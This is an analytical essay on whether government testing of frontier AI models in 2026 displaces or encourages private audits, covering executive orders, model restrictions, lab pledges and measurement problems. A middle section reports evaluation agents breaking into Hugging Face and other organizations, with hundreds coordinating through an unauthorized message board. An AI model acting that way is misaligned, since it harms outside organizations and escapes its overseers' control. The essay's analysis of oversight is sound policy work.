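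According to *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary*, a post on SmarterX's company blog, Ball had worked on AI policy at the White House and was about to join OpenAI. He said the views were his own, but OpenAI was one of the two labs the government had just restricted. He does not oppose government testing. In May he and Frazier had proposed a federal testing period run by CAISI and based on publicly disclosed evaluations, which is nearly the opposite of a classified process run by the NSA.

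The order's text doesn't support his claim. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) emphasizes that section 3(c) rules out using the order to require licenses, but also argues that the same section sets up much of what a compulsory system would need. A later government could use the same threshold, tests and secure access if Congress made participation compulsory.

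The timing also weakens Ball's use of Fable as evidence. The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and the White House didn't finalize it until August, so in June there was no framework to test Fable against. The government suspended the model after its release because of a company's report, using export controls, which the order doesn't mention. Ball and Frazier hadn't included export controls among the three powers they considered in May, when they doubted that a president could force labs into a review. The suspension shows that the government can stop a model, but it doesn't show that the order's testing program decides which models are stopped.

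GPT-5.6 is a better example for Ball because the government intervened before a broad release. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* describes this as the government's decision to restrict access, while Ball describes it as a request. In June the difference may have mattered little to OpenAI, which had just seen what happened to its rival. Leicht wrote in September that labs generally do what the administration indicates it wants because they are afraid to find out what happens if they refuse. He says they won't sue, partly because they plan to go public.

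Ball therefore seems right that labs sometimes need the government's consent in practice, but that need comes more from the government's wider power over them than from the order. The best test would be a lab releasing a powerful model without first offering it to the government. Outsiders might not recognize such a case, because neither the labs nor the government has to disclose who takes part.

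Whether the government publishes its approval requirements also affects private auditors. If a lab knew what the government would test, it could pay an auditor for a practice run. Without that knowledge, it might buy a wider range of tests to prepare for anything officials could ask, or spend the money on lobbyists, since good relations with officials could matter more than test results.

Ball recommended more private auditing because he was dissatisfied with the government's approach. According to SmarterX's summary of the rest of his essay, he wants the government to certify independent auditors, who would check each lab against its own published safety framework. Government testing can thus increase political support for private audits among people who think the government is testing badly. But labs that dislike government testing could also support private audits in the hope of getting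 a more lenient overseer.

### What Anthropic offered afterwards

When Fable returned, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, faster warnings about serious jailbreaks, more joint research, and help with a voluntary industry standard. It said it would assign technical staff to work beside government testers and set aside a significant amount of computing power for them.

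None of the four commitments mentions private auditors. That could be a sign that government testing is crowding out private audits, because an engineer who spends a month helping federal testers can't spend that month helping METR. But the commitments appear in a section about working with the government, where private auditors might not come up anyway, and Anthropic could have hired more engineers.

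In the same post, Anthropic announced a program on HackerOne, a platform where security researchers report vulnerabilities, for people who find ways around Fable's cyber safeguards. It also promised a team to monitor the main channels for such reports around the clock. This is probably the clearest increase in private scrutiny to follow directly from a government action in 2026. It is much less than an audit because the researchers use the public model and see none of the company's records.

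Anthropic also began drafting a shared scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. The draft scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far it takes the attacker beyond what other tools can do;
- how many kinds of attack it works for;
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack;
- how easily other people could discover it.

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon jailbreak would score low on the first criterion because weaker models could do the same things. The company had an interest in a scale that would have made its suspension look unjustified. A shared scale could still make private evaluators' work more useful, provided that the government accepted it and the labs didn't do all the scoring. An evaluator could report a minor jailbreak without much fear that the government would shut the model down, and a lab would find it harder to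 dismiss a high score.

### The summer's attacks and September's pledges

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a hacking evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorized message board and about 700 had joined the attack. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during badly configured evaluations, the Anadolu Agency reported.

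These attacks clearly led to some outside scrutiny, since METR would have had nothing to investigate without the break-in at Hugging Face. But the investigation was narrow. Leicht says that when developers invite evaluators in after an incident, the evaluators get "all of six days" and then have to explain everything they weren't allowed to do. He adds that the government neither required nor rewarded even that much access.

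The attacks also strengthened the case for compulsory audits. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) used the summer's failures to argue for the FRONTIER Act and its licensed verification organizations. The same events made labs more likely to invite evaluators and politicians more likely to consider a mandate, so it could easily look as if one trend had caused the other.

On September 12 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to hosting embedded outside evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. An embedded evaluator stays in the lab instead of visiting before each release. Leicht imagines a few people from an outside organization reading the lab's internal messages and logs and asking to speak to executives.

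Such evaluators would repeat little of what the federal program does. That program tests a model's hacking abilities shortly before release, but the recent incidents involved models that the labs hadn't released, as Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. They want embedded auditors to question researchers about work that AI systems did for them, and to halt any work that nobody at the lab understands. A federal test of the finished model would be a poor substitute. The pledges may therefore have been a response to something government testing had missed, which isn't quite the same as government testing making private work more productive.

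Leicht argues that government support would make private evaluators stronger. He thinks that if the White House merely said it wanted evaluators inside the labs, labs would grant more access for fear of something worse, and evaluators would find it easier to recruit. Evaluators could also be more critical once labs could no longer turn them away. He considers METR the only organization currently close to being able to do the whole job, with Apollo Research some way behind.

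This account of how crowding in could happen is plausible, but an evaluator whose access depends on phone calls from the White House depends on the administration instead of the lab. CAISI's experience suggests that this could be just as limiting. Leicht recognizes that evaluators might become too close to the labs and would themselves need government oversight, but he says little about what happens if officials want good news.

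The White House Accord of September 29 partly created the arrangement he wanted. Its signatories accepted outside audits. After a separate meeting with six of them on December 3, the White House said those six had agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31. If all six sign contracts, private audits will have increased soon after federal testing expanded. But the White House pushed for both, so audits could increase even if federal testing had no effect on them. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but weren't among the five companies with CAISI agreements in May. If their audits are as thorough as the other companies', that will suggest White House pressure mattered more than experience with government testing.

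State laws also added pressure in the same months. Illinois's governor signed the state's audit requirement on July 6, and AVERI has since piloted a secure way for auditors to see a lab's non-public information. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) presents this as one way to provide the access that the law will soon require. The approaching mandate seems to make this private group's work more valuable before any compulsory audit has taken place. But AVERI supported the Illinois bill and already planned to use secure access in its audits, so it might have run the pilot without the law.

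### Looking for the effect in system cards

Labs publish a report called a system card with most major models, describing the tests they ran and sometimes the outsiders who helped. Counting the private evaluators in these cards before and after government testing expanded would miss most of what matters for measuring crowding out, including how much time each evaluator had. Two cards could list the same three evaluators even if each had a month with the first model and four days with the second.

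Anthropic's account of the testing before Fable's release mentions "multiple private third-party organizations" without naming them. It gives a single total of thousands of hours for those organizations, two governments and the company's own staff, so readers can't tell whether private evaluators did less than before while governments did more.

The disclosure rules in California's SB 53 make comparisons over time even harder. A lab that had always used two evaluators but never mentioned them would have to disclose their involvement from January 2026, and the apparent increase in its use of evaluators would be due entirely to the new law.

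The fact that labs joined CAISI's program at different times offers some help. A researcher could compare the three labs that signed in May 2026 with the two that had been in the program since 2024. Anything that affected all five equally, such as SB 53, would cancel out. Suppose private evaluators spent the following number of hours on each lab's main model. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Before May 2026 | After May 2026 | Change |
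|---|---|---|---|
| Labs with agreements since 2024 | 400 | 500 | +100 |
| Labs that signed in May 2026 | 100 | 150 | +50 |

Private testing grew by 50 hours at the labs that had just joined and by 100 at the two older participants, Anthropic and OpenAI. The difference looks like crowding out, but it may also reflect the attacks that the older participants' agents made on real organizations that summer. If the attacks alone added 80 hours of outside testing at those two labs, their testing would otherwise have grown by only 20, and the new participants' increase of 50 would look like crowding in. Nobody can observe how many hours the attacks added, and a comparison of two labs with three would be fragile even if they could.

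Comparing different kinds of tests within one lab would avoid some of these difficulties. The June order covers hacking, so if it crowds out private work, an evaluator's hacking tests should shrink relative to its tests for deception. But the summer's hacking attacks probably made labs and evaluators more interested in hacking tests, which could hide the effect. Tests for biological and chemical risks are also a poor comparison for hacking tests, because CAISI tests for those risks separately.

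Better records from evaluators would help more than further analysis of the cards. Bodkin and colleagues describe AEF-1, a voluntary checklist from the AI Evaluator Forum that evaluators can use to show how much independence, access and transparency they had. If evaluators published a completed checklist for every job, along with the hours they worked, a researcher could see whether evaluators' access grew or shrank without relying on the lab's account.

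The government knows which models the NSA considered "covered" and which fell just short. It could compare private testing of models just above and just below the threshold, as Amengual and Distelhorst did with factories that barely passed or failed Gap's inspections. Outside researchers can't do this because the threshold is classified, and it may take years before enough frontier models fall near it to make the comparison informative.
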